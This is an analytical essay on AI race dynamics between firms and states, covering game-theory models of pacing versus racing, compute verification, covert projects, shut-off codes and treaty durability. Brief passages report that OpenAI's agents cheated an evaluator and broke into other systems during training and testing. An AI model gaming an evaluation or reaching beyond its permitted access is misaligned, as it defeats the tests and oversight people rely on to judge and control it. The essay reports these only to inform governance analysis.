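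B would still much prefer a complete stop, and A would have to accept a bad result after spending heavily on the system. They would also need a test that the system could not cheat, and OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator in 2026.

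## Whether rivals can hold a common pace over time

A country that chooses only once between racing and stopping cannot react to what its rival does. Real developers can change speed at any time and watch whether others do the same. If one breaks a common pace, the others can punish it by racing too, but it may build up a lead before anyone notices.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would develop AI at a safe speed without a government making them. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

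### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits at any moment. If the firm then pauses, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

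The model has five main quantities. The values below are invented, and all rates are per year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| g | Speed of the safety threshold, where full racing speed is 1 | 0.5 |
| α (alpha) | Rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit | 0.30 |
| β (beta) | Rate at which its rival's progress at full speed lowers its profit | 0.25 |
| r | Rate at which firms discount future profits | 0.10 |
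| λ (lambda) | Hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes above the threshold | 0.04 |

Suppose both firms start level on the threshold. If they advance along it at speed g forever, their profits grow by g(α − β), or 2.5% a year, and they face no danger. The value of all future profits to each firm, as a multiple of its current annual profit, is:

1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.10 − 0.025) = 13.3

If both race forever, profits grow by 5% a year until a disaster ends them:

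1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.05 + 0.04) = 11.1

Both firms would therefore do better by pacing. With these values, that is true whenever the hazard is above 2.5% a year.

### Why the better outcome may not be stable

An outcome is stable if neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. A racing firm goes at full speed whatever happens. A pacing firm follows these rules:

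- If the firms are level, it races up to the threshold and then advances along it. If they are slightly above the threshold, it pauses until safety catches up.
- If it is behind, it races until it draws level.
- If it is ahead, it does whatever pays best against a follower that is racing. It often waits for the follower, but sometimes it races on for a while first, or forever.

Suppose one firm slows to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing. The rival still crosses the threshold, so the danger is the same as before. The slower firm's profits shrink by 10% a year, and its future profits are worth 1 / (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.04) = 4.2, compared with 11.1 if it had raced. A firm that expects its rival to race will therefore race too, even though both would prefer to hold the safe speed.

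But if both firms are pacing and one speeds up, the other sees this at once and starts racing. The firm that broke the pace then gets 11.1 instead of 13.3, so it has no reason to do it. Racing and pacing are both stable in this example. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the result depends on where the hazard lies:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 2.5% here, only racing is stable. Either firm can secure the value of joint racing simply by racing, and that is more than pacing would give it.
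- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, which is 15%, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

(If the hazard grows as the firms move further above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

The cutoffs reflect what a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each loses only 2.5 percentage points of annual profit growth, because its rival's restraint offsets most of the loss. A leader that slows alone loses 15 points, so slowing alone makes sense only if it avoids a hazard of at least 15%. If the hazard is higher than that, a firm with a small lead would rather stay on the threshold for a while than keep racing, even against a rival that never slows.

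The middle range resembles an assurance game, so public calls for pacing by the heads of AI companies could help if rivals believed them. Firms could also talk to one another, but the legal publication Lawfare warns that a pause might violate American antitrust law if it looks like a detailed agreement among competitors about when to release products. The pacing strategy needs no contract, since each firm only responds to what it sees the other do. But each firm must expect the other to pace, and that expectation would be hard to create without discussion.

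Firms also have to start early enough. If two level firms have already passed the threshold, they give up growth by pausing and remain in danger until safety catches up. With the example's figures, both prefer pausing to racing only if safety will need less than about 3.2 years to catch up. Similarly, players of Intelligence Rising sometimes paused early but never delayed a finished system.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.5% and 3%, and racing would no longer be stable at a hazard of 4%. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

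### The gain from hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag of L years between building a model and deploying it. Until a model is deployed, it is hidden from the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

A cheat can now race for L years while its rival paces. Once the rival notices and races too, both are at full speed, so the cheat keeps its lead of (1 − g)L. With a constant hazard, their formula for the value of cheating becomes:

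B(L) = (e^(cL) − 1) / c + 11.1 × e^(cL), where c = α − gβ − r − λ = 0.035

The first term is the cheat's profit before the rival can respond, and the second is the value of racing afterwards with a lead. Keeping to the common pace is worth 13.3, while cheating is worth 12.5 if the rival takes one year to respond and 14.0 if it takes two. Pacing therefore breaks down if firms can hide their progress for more than about 19 months.

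The same formulas give different limits for other hazards:

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Stable if progress is visible | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 13.3 | Racing | None |
| 3% | 12.5 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing | About 6 months |
| 4% | 11.1 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing | About 19 months |
| 6% | 9.1 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing | About 3.6 years |
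| 16% | 4.8 | 13.3 | Pacing | Any length |

Secrecy undermines pacing most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. At a hazard of 3%, a firm that can hide seven months of progress has a reason to cheat, but at 6% it would need to hide nearly four years of progress. The lag model also uses a looser test of stability, under which joint racing is stable at every hazard. If the firms start level and one races regardless, the other cannot remove the danger by slowing down.

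### What firms would have to disclose

A firm that wants its rival to keep to a common pace has a reason to reveal its internal models early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside companies and track models before release. This would shorten the delay before rivals learn of a new model only if the evaluators could quickly share their results with rivals, not just with the company's own board.

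The assumption that hidden models are harmless until deployment is too optimistic, because OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during training and testing in 2026. If internal models are dangerous too, a rival that secretly exceeds the agreed pace has less to gain, since it takes on the risk before it earns anything. But it also endangers everyone else before they know it has cheated.

Firms could reveal how capable their models are while keeping their methods secret. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the more radical step of publishing every discovery about capabilities immediately. No lab could then get ahead of the others, and each would bear the full danger that its research added, so all would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan points out that real labs publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals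 can read what they publish.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness could make a close race more dangerous. But the countries in their model choose a level of safety only once, so they cannot use the information that openness provides to detect a broken promise and respond to it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, raises a better-founded worry about openness. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where neither would gain from continuing alone. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the other firm keeps racing for a long time after the first one stops. Both firms may then be unwilling to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes stable.

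In the model, each firm may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. With little trust, every stable outcome is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might either stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can keep either firm from stopping first, because each loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Much faster detection solves this problem, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow promptly. A modest improvement in transparency might therefore backfire when a commitment is hard to reverse, such as dismantling chip factories. A firm that can resume at any time risks less by slowing first.

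### A race with a winner

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, no firm ever wins, and one that falls behind earns less but stays in business. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race with a decisive winner. In each round, each of two states chooses to deploy the most powerful technology it can build, a weaker version it understands better, or nothing. Deploying the more powerful version improves a state's chances of victory but puts both states in greater danger.

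There are three levels of knowledge, and in every round each state has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state at the top level can deploy the technology without danger, which gives both states a reason to wait. Enmity is measured on the same scale as in Armstrong and colleagues' model but stays below 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster.

In this model, safety research can increase the overall danger. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, the states can hold back from using the most powerful version until they have made it safe if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If the chance is below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have. Lowering the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Larger reductions eventually make the race safer.

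This is a useful warning against relying on safety research alone, though the effect need not be so strong. In one of Gan's calculations, three racing labs have to devote 25% of their compute to safety, up from 5%. They respond by increasing their research on capabilities, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%. With a common limit on speed as well, it falls to 4%.

The state that is behind can also be the more dangerous one. If it strongly fears losing, and its technology is good enough to give it a reasonable chance of winning, it may deploy before it knows how to do so safely. Catching up can make it more careful, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower also races to catch up but adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm.

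If China is a capable and frightened follower of this kind, keeping it just behind might be more dangerous than letting it catch up. But Stafford and his co-authors caution against using the model as a general reason to help a rival that is behind. They see more promise in reducing enmity, which never increases the lowest achievable risk in their model.

Despite these differences, both models have a middle range in which expectations matter most. In that range, each state will hold back only if it expects the other to, and the gap between the safest and most dangerous stable outcomes is widest. Because two such different models share this result, it is more likely to be a general feature of dangerous races.

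A leader could also offer its rival something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is within a certain range. Fudenberg and Koh leave out bargains of this kind, so they may underestimate what rivals can agree on when the danger is low.

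### More than two developers

Gan's model of the commercial race shows how much harder restraint could become with a third competitor. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Gan took the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results illustrate the incentives but are not forecasts.

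Three racing labs each put half their compute into capabilities research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace best for the group, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, the other two would cut capabilities research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance would fall only to 57%.

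The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% for two to 81% for four or five. With more competitors, each lab has more rivals to take the commercial prize from and counts a smaller share of the total danger as its own.

But the labs in Gan's model each choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's argument about visible, irreversible stops extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the remaining firms will see it. The number of competitors may therefore matter less if they can all see one another's progress, though this visibility is harder to arrange among five companies than between two.

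### When nobody knows the risk

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms know the hazard and the position of the safety threshold, but real developers know neither. Suppose one firm thinks the hazard is 2% and the other thinks it is 4%. The first values joint racing at 14.3 and joint pacing at 13.3, so it races. The second would prefer that both pace, but it will not pace alone, so the first firm's lower estimate is enough to make both race.

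Even firms that agreed on the hazard could disagree about how fast they could safely advance. A firm moving at what it believed to be a safe speed would look like it was cheating to a more cautious rival, which might then start racing in response. Agreed safety tests would be valuable for this reason alone, even if they were imperfect.

Treating the speed of safety progress as fixed is another simplification. Companies can move researchers and compute into safety work, and a pause might free more of both. Each company would also be tempted to leave safety work to its rival, since the results would protect them both.

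### What changes when the rivals are states

Stronger competition makes pacing easier in one respect. If β rose from 0.25 to 0.29 in the first example, both firms would do better by pacing at any hazard above 0.5%, because most of what each gained by racing would come at the other's expense. But β describes a gradual loss of profit, and a state that fears conquest has more at stake.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a cheat only by racing, which endangers the punisher too. A state might instead sabotage the cheat's data centres to take away its lead. That threat could deter cheating, but a state that expected sabotage might hide its projects, which would make cheating slower to detect and so more attractive.

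*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models states' desire for control directly. Two countries pause with the follower six months behind, but both keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it started after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

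The leader has less and less time to discover cheating and respond, so the countries need more and more monitoring to deter it. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. In Gan's main example, the agreement can last about 19 months. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, it can last only 11 months.

If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the agreement cannot start at the same monitoring cost. If both countries verifiably do the same amount of safety research during the pause, the agreement can last more than 25 months. These timings depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, but the response time shrinks because compute grows. That strengthens the case for limiting chip production during a pause, as one of Plan A's contributors proposed.

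Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about what happens when the danger is very high. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, high danger makes a common pace secure, because a state that cheats fears disaster as much as its rival does. In Gan's example, a state values controlling the outcome four times as much as surviving without control, so it may still be tempted to cheat. If a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the other state would rather stay paused than join it. Its threat to race is not believable, so better monitoring cannot deter cheating.

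After about six months of safety research during the pause, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat of one believable. But the agreement would have to last those six months without a believable threat, and by month 10 monitoring would again cost too much. Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful result therefore applies to states only if their leaders fear a shared disaster more than they want control.

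## Whether cheating can be detected and promises kept

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, rivals can hold a common pace only if each discovers within about 19 months that the other has sped up. Inspectors would have physical evidence, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that few factories can make. But a country that reached superintelligence first might break its promises openly, because the others could no longer punish it.

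### What inspectors would check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's science advisers, lists several things that inspectors could verify now or soon. They include how much compute a party has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training new models instead of running finished ones. A treaty that limited AI development would need checks at five points:

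| What inspectors check | Main methods | Readiness | What the checks expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Auditors at factories follow each shipment | Nearly ready | Customers and order sizes |
| Existing chips | Sales records, electricity use, intelligence, short-notice inspections | Possible now, but untried on a world scale | The size and location of company and military data centres |
| Use of data centres | Devices that record network traffic | One to a few years away | Model designs and users' conversations, unless the devices protect them |
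| Large training runs | Declarations compared with records of chip use | Inspectors on site first, devices later | Training methods |
| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Could start soon, but the least reliable | Unpublished ideas and researchers' private contacts |

New chips are the easiest to track. Astral Codex Ten points out that only a few companies design them, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few make them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Both governments would send auditors to all of these factories. Getting political agreement to these audits may be harder than counting the chips, since Chinese officials would be inspecting the most valuable industry in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory.

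To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies combine sales records with reports from owners, measurements of electricity use and tips from insiders. Inspectors could also check their count against the factory records. If the records show ten million chips and inspectors find the 98.5% that the AI Futures Project expects, both governments know that 150,000 are missing, even if they don't know where they are. Some of those will have broken, so owners would have to document the chips they scrap.

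Smuggling makes it harder for a government to declare its country's chips honestly. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project points out that the Chinese government cannot prove where China's chips are unless it knows. Smugglers hide chips from Beijing as well as from Washington. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them.

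The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities supports its ban on training at 10^24 FLOP much better than its approval requirement at 10^22 FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 calculations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^24.

Research is the hardest activity to check because a new algorithm may be only a page of mathematics. Scher and colleagues think the task is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview them and protect whistleblowers. They would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research. This approach will become less reliable as AI does more of the research, because a project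 with fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers. Such a project would still need chips to run the AI, though.

### Looking inside a data centre

A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a dangerous one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special devices inside each data centre and a separate facility, checked by both sides, that could analyse sensitive records without revealing them.

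MIRI has published a more detailed design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that moves between machines.
2. The operator commits to a record of the work, for instance by handing over a digital fingerprint of it, and so cannot alter the record later.
3. Inspectors choose a small random sample from the record.
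4. Computers with no outside connection examine the sample and repeat the calculations. If the results differ from the record, the operator has some explaining to do.

Inspectors can save work by repeating only a random sample of a training run's calculations. If they repeat one in a thousand, an operator who misreports a single calculation has a 99.9% chance of escaping notice. But a large training run consists of an enormous number of calculations, and an operator who misreports 10,000 of them has only about a 0.005% chance of escaping notice.

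The design also allows for zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove a statement about a calculation without revealing anything else about it. They would protect secrets better than repeating the calculation, but they are not yet mature enough to rely on.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who has recommended grants to organisations building monitoring technology, expects it to be ready one to two years after work begins in earnest. Kokotajlo estimates that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. That is cheap for the industry, but the development time matters more, because a government that waits for a crisis before funding the work will have to rely on inspectors until the devices are ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends starting the research early to reduce the cost of inspection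 and the risk to secrets. It is much less optimistic about verifying detailed rules for AI inside mobile devices such as weapons, because no army wants a rival to open them.

How often inspectors look is as important as how much they see. Kokotajlo worries that if government auditors came once a month, a company could use the weeks between visits for forbidden work, or pass it off as safety research. Plan A would therefore have companies publish a live record of what happens in their research data centres, so that rivals who could recognise a dangerous experiment could raise the alarm. This would shorten the delay that Fudenberg and Koh found so damaging, but companies would lose nearly all their technical secrets, which the MIRI design tries to protect.

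The public might lose privacy too. Kokotajlo says data centres serving customers would remain private. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one critic called this guarantee weak, because governments would have physical access to the traffic. The plan would give full privacy to at most 100,000 H100s' worth of chips worldwide and partial privacy to 100 million, while up to 100 billion would have none. A co-author replied that the plan would still work with a far larger private share. A larger share would help only while governments respected it, and a ruler who wanted to read people's conversations with AI would already have the equipment to do so.

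### Why a limit on training compute wears out

The case for limiting the size of training runs depends on dangerous models needing large runs. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates of training compute for only some well-known models, because little data is public. Suppose a company trained a frontier model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and outsiders estimated 2 × 10^26. A treaty that applied only above 10^26 FLOP would not cover this model, but a government that relied on the outside estimate might think it did.

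The MIRI draft's ban starts at a hundredth of that figure, so it would cover training runs that such a treaty would miss. But better algorithms would weaken the ban. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need only a sixth of the compute to get the same result a year later. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^24 in about 2.6 years. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same reduction would take about 6.6 years.

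Governments could respond by lowering the threshold every year, but it would eventually reach the computers of ordinary businesses and universities. They could also restrict research, as the draft does. Or they could limit a model's abilities instead of its training compute, which would catch a dangerous model trained with little compute. But testers can only measure a model's abilities after training, and OpenAI's agents have already cheated one evaluator. A treaty would probably need a compute limit to identify training runs in advance and capability tests to catch dangerous models the limit misses.

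Chips still matter as algorithms improve, because developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A cap on a country's total compute could therefore slow progress even when a cap on single runs does not. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if adopted today, but less effective if AI or the methods for developing it advanced first.

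### How long a covert project would need

The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reader discussing *Additional research for Plan A* quoted its more detailed estimate that a Chinese project could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This range is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true figure. The team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

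A simple sum shows how much the decade depends on algorithms. A project with 1.5% of the world's compute has one sixty-seventh of the total. Assume that everyone else has stopped, that the best existing model represents the whole world's compute, and that an improvement in algorithms is worth as much as the same increase in compute. The time the project needs to match that model is then:

years = log(size of the gap) / log(yearly improvement in algorithms)

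| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.5% of compute against the whole world (67-fold gap) | 0.1% against the whole world (1,000-fold gap) | 1.5% against a company with 15% (10-fold gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |
| Twofold | 6 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 10 years | 17 years | 5.7 years |

On the first comparison, catching up takes a decade only if algorithms improve about 1.5-fold a year, far more slowly than Ho and colleagues estimate.

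The last column is the most worrying, because no single developer has the whole world's compute. Even Google had only about 15% of it. DeepSeek had less compute than this hypothetical covert project, yet leading Chinese companies were less than a year behind American ones. But DeepSeek could read American research and learn from American models, while a covert project under the MIRI draft would have much less new work to copy.

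The most important omission is the compute that research itself needs. Ho and colleagues measured progress when many companies were running huge numbers of experiments and often publishing the results. A hidden project would have to make its discoveries with a small fraction of the industry's machines and people. If it took four years to make the progress that the whole industry now makes in one, the 2.3 years would become more than nine. The AI Futures Project's estimate is therefore believable if the hidden project has to invent most of its own algorithms, but much too optimistic if it can get them from elsewhere.

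Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their research, so a covert project could get many of its ideas from them. The plan tries to compensate by making most progress come from additional chips, which the project could not copy. The most advanced AI systems would then keep improving while the project tried to catch up.

To gain a decisive advantage, the project would also have to go well beyond existing frontier models, not just match them, and stay secret throughout. If intelligence agencies had a 20% chance of finding it each year (an invented figure), it would have about a 60% chance of staying hidden for 2.3 years but only an 11% chance for ten.

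Other omissions make the sum too optimistic. A government that hid chips might also hide a copy of the best existing model and use it to do research. One Plan A author considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated programming than if it begins a year earlier. By the end of 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, so this may be the most urgent argument for an early agreement.

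A single discovery could also close the gap at once. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that new designs that work dramatically better on far less compute have been rare. The chance of another is a reason to keep looking for hidden projects after the first count of chips, but it hardly makes the count useless.

Kokotajlo makes a different argument for tolerating the remaining risk. Anyone who believes that a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies, with vastly more compute, to get there within months if nobody stops them, so fear of covert projects is also a reason to fear the race. This is persuasive to someone who mainly worries about losing control of AI, but a government that mainly fears its rival may still prefer a race it is winning to a treaty that might leave only the rival racing.

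### Why the winner would keep its word

Even perfect inspection only shows that a country has kept its promises so far. Keeping a promise may be in a country's interest today but not once it has become stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose a country would gain 40 points by breaking a promise, and the others could impose a penalty worth 100. It should keep its word if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 40%. But if superintelligence lets it block all but 20 points of the penalty, it gains by breaking the promise even if punishment is certain. The repeated punishments that sustain a common pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model would not deter it either if winning made it dominant, because it would have no later rounds to worry about.

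The facilitators of Intelligence Rising thought an autonomy guarantee, a promise to respect every state's independence, was often necessary. But the country that won the AI race would have to keep this promise when other countries could no longer force it to. The guarantee would be more believable if they could check how the winner had trained its AI. Kokotajlo wants developers to publish exactly what values they give their systems, so a rival could see whether an AI would refuse to help conquer a neighbour. But even if developers learned to make such refusals reliable, whoever controlled the AI could retrain it after the inspectors had left.

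The guarantee is more likely to hold if neither country gets far enough ahead to break it. Plan A is meant to prevent such a lead by setting a common ceiling on capabilities and raising it for both countries at once. A nuclear-armed country that falls behind may also be able to defend its independence, if Fearon is right that AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence. If both states can still hurt each other, the guarantee is an ordinary diplomatic promise, and governments often keep those, though they sometimes break them.

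### Shut-off codes and data centres abroad

Plan A tries to solve the commitment problem by letting each country destroy the other's new AI chips, an arrangement its authors call mutually assured compute destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on sabotaging whatever a rival had built, whereas under Plan A the two countries would agree on the means of destruction and build them in. Kokotajlo describes two methods and would use both:

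- *Shut-off codes:* New American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States.
- *Foreign sites:* The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Each side could then seize or destroy the other's machines without bombing its cities.

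The measure is meant to return both countries to roughly their pre-deal positions if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo thinks that without such a measure, a country that was one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, simply because it had built so many more chips.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that how much that acceleration matters depends on how dangerous an uncontrolled race would already be. If such a race were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the usual danger were 10%, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept AI from improving itself explosively, the stored-up chips could greatly increase the risk. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* also points to a stockpile of algorithms, which no code can switch off. Companies would publish algorithms that governments considered too dangerous to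 use, and a country that left the deal could start using all of them immediately.

The threat to destroy compute may also be hard to believe, because a country that shut off its rival's chips would expect to lose its own in return. Suppose that a country would lose 10 points in the first year if it lost its new chips, on the scale of the earlier examples, where a disaster is worth −500. It would carry out the threat if it thought its rival's project had more than a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If its economy later depended on AI so heavily that the loss was 60 points, that threshold would rise to 12%. The threat would therefore become less credible as the stock of chips became more dangerous.

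Kokotajlo accepts that governments might back down. In one of his scenarios, American companies make real progress on alignment and announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to wreck their own economies over it, so they let the companies proceed and hope for the best. He still thinks this is better than the present race, because the world would have had several more years to examine the evidence. He thinks the plan is most likely to fail through a mistaken judgement of this kind, made by regulators who could see everything.

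The critic who objected to surveillance had several objections to the button as well:

- There is no clear alarm. Radar can show that missiles are on their way, but experts would argue about whether an AI project had become dangerous.
- A country might press the button for some other reason. If China's economy needed AI chips less than America's did, it could gain by destroying both countries' supplies. An unstable leader might press it for no good reason at all.
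- The plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In its own example, from 2031, a Chinese company begins to develop AI that learns continuously on the job, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree to ban it. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose members wrote down rules for settling disputes.

The author who replied said the team had discussed how much structure to impose and would gladly accept a better procedure. The critic suspects there isn't one, because any rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. A joint technical panel could narrow the disagreement by agreeing in advance which test results would require a project to stop. The two governments would still have to decide how to respond to a danger nobody had foreseen.

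Kokotajlo wants pressing the button to hurt the government that does it enough that none would use it over a tariff, but not so much that one facing complete loss of power would hold back. Governments would therefore have to deal with a wide range of smaller violations through sanctions and ordinary diplomacy. Since destroying the monitored chips would make hidden ones more valuable, a government would also have to be confident that it had found nearly all the hidden chips before it pressed the button.

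Foreign sites avoid the technical problem that a government might suspect its rival of having found a way around the codes, but they create political problems. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land, although both are sovereign countries with interests of their own. He and Mazarr both doubt that making data centres easy to destroy would make the world more stable. Kokotajlo expects some country to volunteer as a host in return for money, a share of the machines and a say in how others use them. But each host would be another government able to destroy the data centres.

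### How verifiable treaties ended

Arms control offers some evidence about whether secret cheating or open withdrawal is the greater danger. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, failed without anyone discovering a secret arsenal. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine, though it said it would still respect the caps, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

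International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 anyway, objecting that some limits would expire too soon and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

Cheating has damaged other agreements. The United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors. A few cases cannot give reliable odds, but they suggest that inspection makes large-scale secret cheating harder but does little to stop a government willing to leave openly.

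An AI treaty would face this danger for a long time. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, which is roughly what Plan A needs, and a 21% chance of lasting thirty, which the MIRI draft might need. At 10% a year, its chance of lasting ten years would be 35%. Any ten-year period includes at least two American presidential elections, and changes of president often disrupted agreements in Intelligence Rising.

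The more useful lesson from Iran may be how negotiators chose the limits. They aimed to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, at about a year so that other countries could respond if it broke the deal. Warheads and enriched uranium take time to produce, but a country that left an AI treaty could restart its existing chips the same day. New START allowed either side to withdraw with three months' notice. If a country could reach superintelligence in one month, the same clause in an AI treaty would protect nobody unless the country leaving had to switch off its new chips on the day it gave notice.

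## Two powers, a club or all countries

The United States and China could settle inspections, shut-off codes and notice periods between themselves. But Taiwan makes many of the chips, Chinese companies reportedly train models in Southeast Asian data centres, and a third country could carry on the race after the first two had stopped. Theories of how to build AI governance differ mainly on when these other countries should come in and how much say they should have. Most proposals resemble one of these designs:

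| | US-China core | Certification club | Universal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Washington and Beijing, later perhaps a few others | The founding states, with extra weight for those with leading AI industries | All member states |
| Who checks | The two governments, helped by a joint technical body | National regulators check companies, and the club checks the regulators | UN inspectors, if the members agree to admit any |
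| What members gain | Protection from each other's projects, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Trade in AI products and chips | A vote, training and access to technology |
| What happens to outsiders | Chip embargoes, sanctions and perhaps disruption of their projects | They lose the members' markets and chips | Few countries are outside, and those that ignore the rules face little punishment |

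### A core that others join

Scher and colleagues would start the MIRI draft's executive council with only the United States and China because an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries could therefore start alone but would soon need everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect other governments to join once they understand the danger better, and would use benefits, sanctions and visa bans to persuade the rest.

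On this view, a club of democracies would leave out the country best placed to overtake them, and a negotiation among all countries would take too long. But a two-power core depends on two governments that distrust each other, and every other country would have to obey rules it had no part in writing.

Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, proposes extending an existing understanding to more countries. In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Sun would encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, then take it to the United Nations. Most governments would find this an easy promise to make, since few want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. A limit on training would be harder to extend this way, because each new member would have to give something up.

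### A club that controls its market

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work like this:

1. The members agree on minimum standards. They might require licences for training runs above 10^24 FLOP, for companies that do a lot of training, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
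2. Each government puts the standards into law and regulates its own companies.
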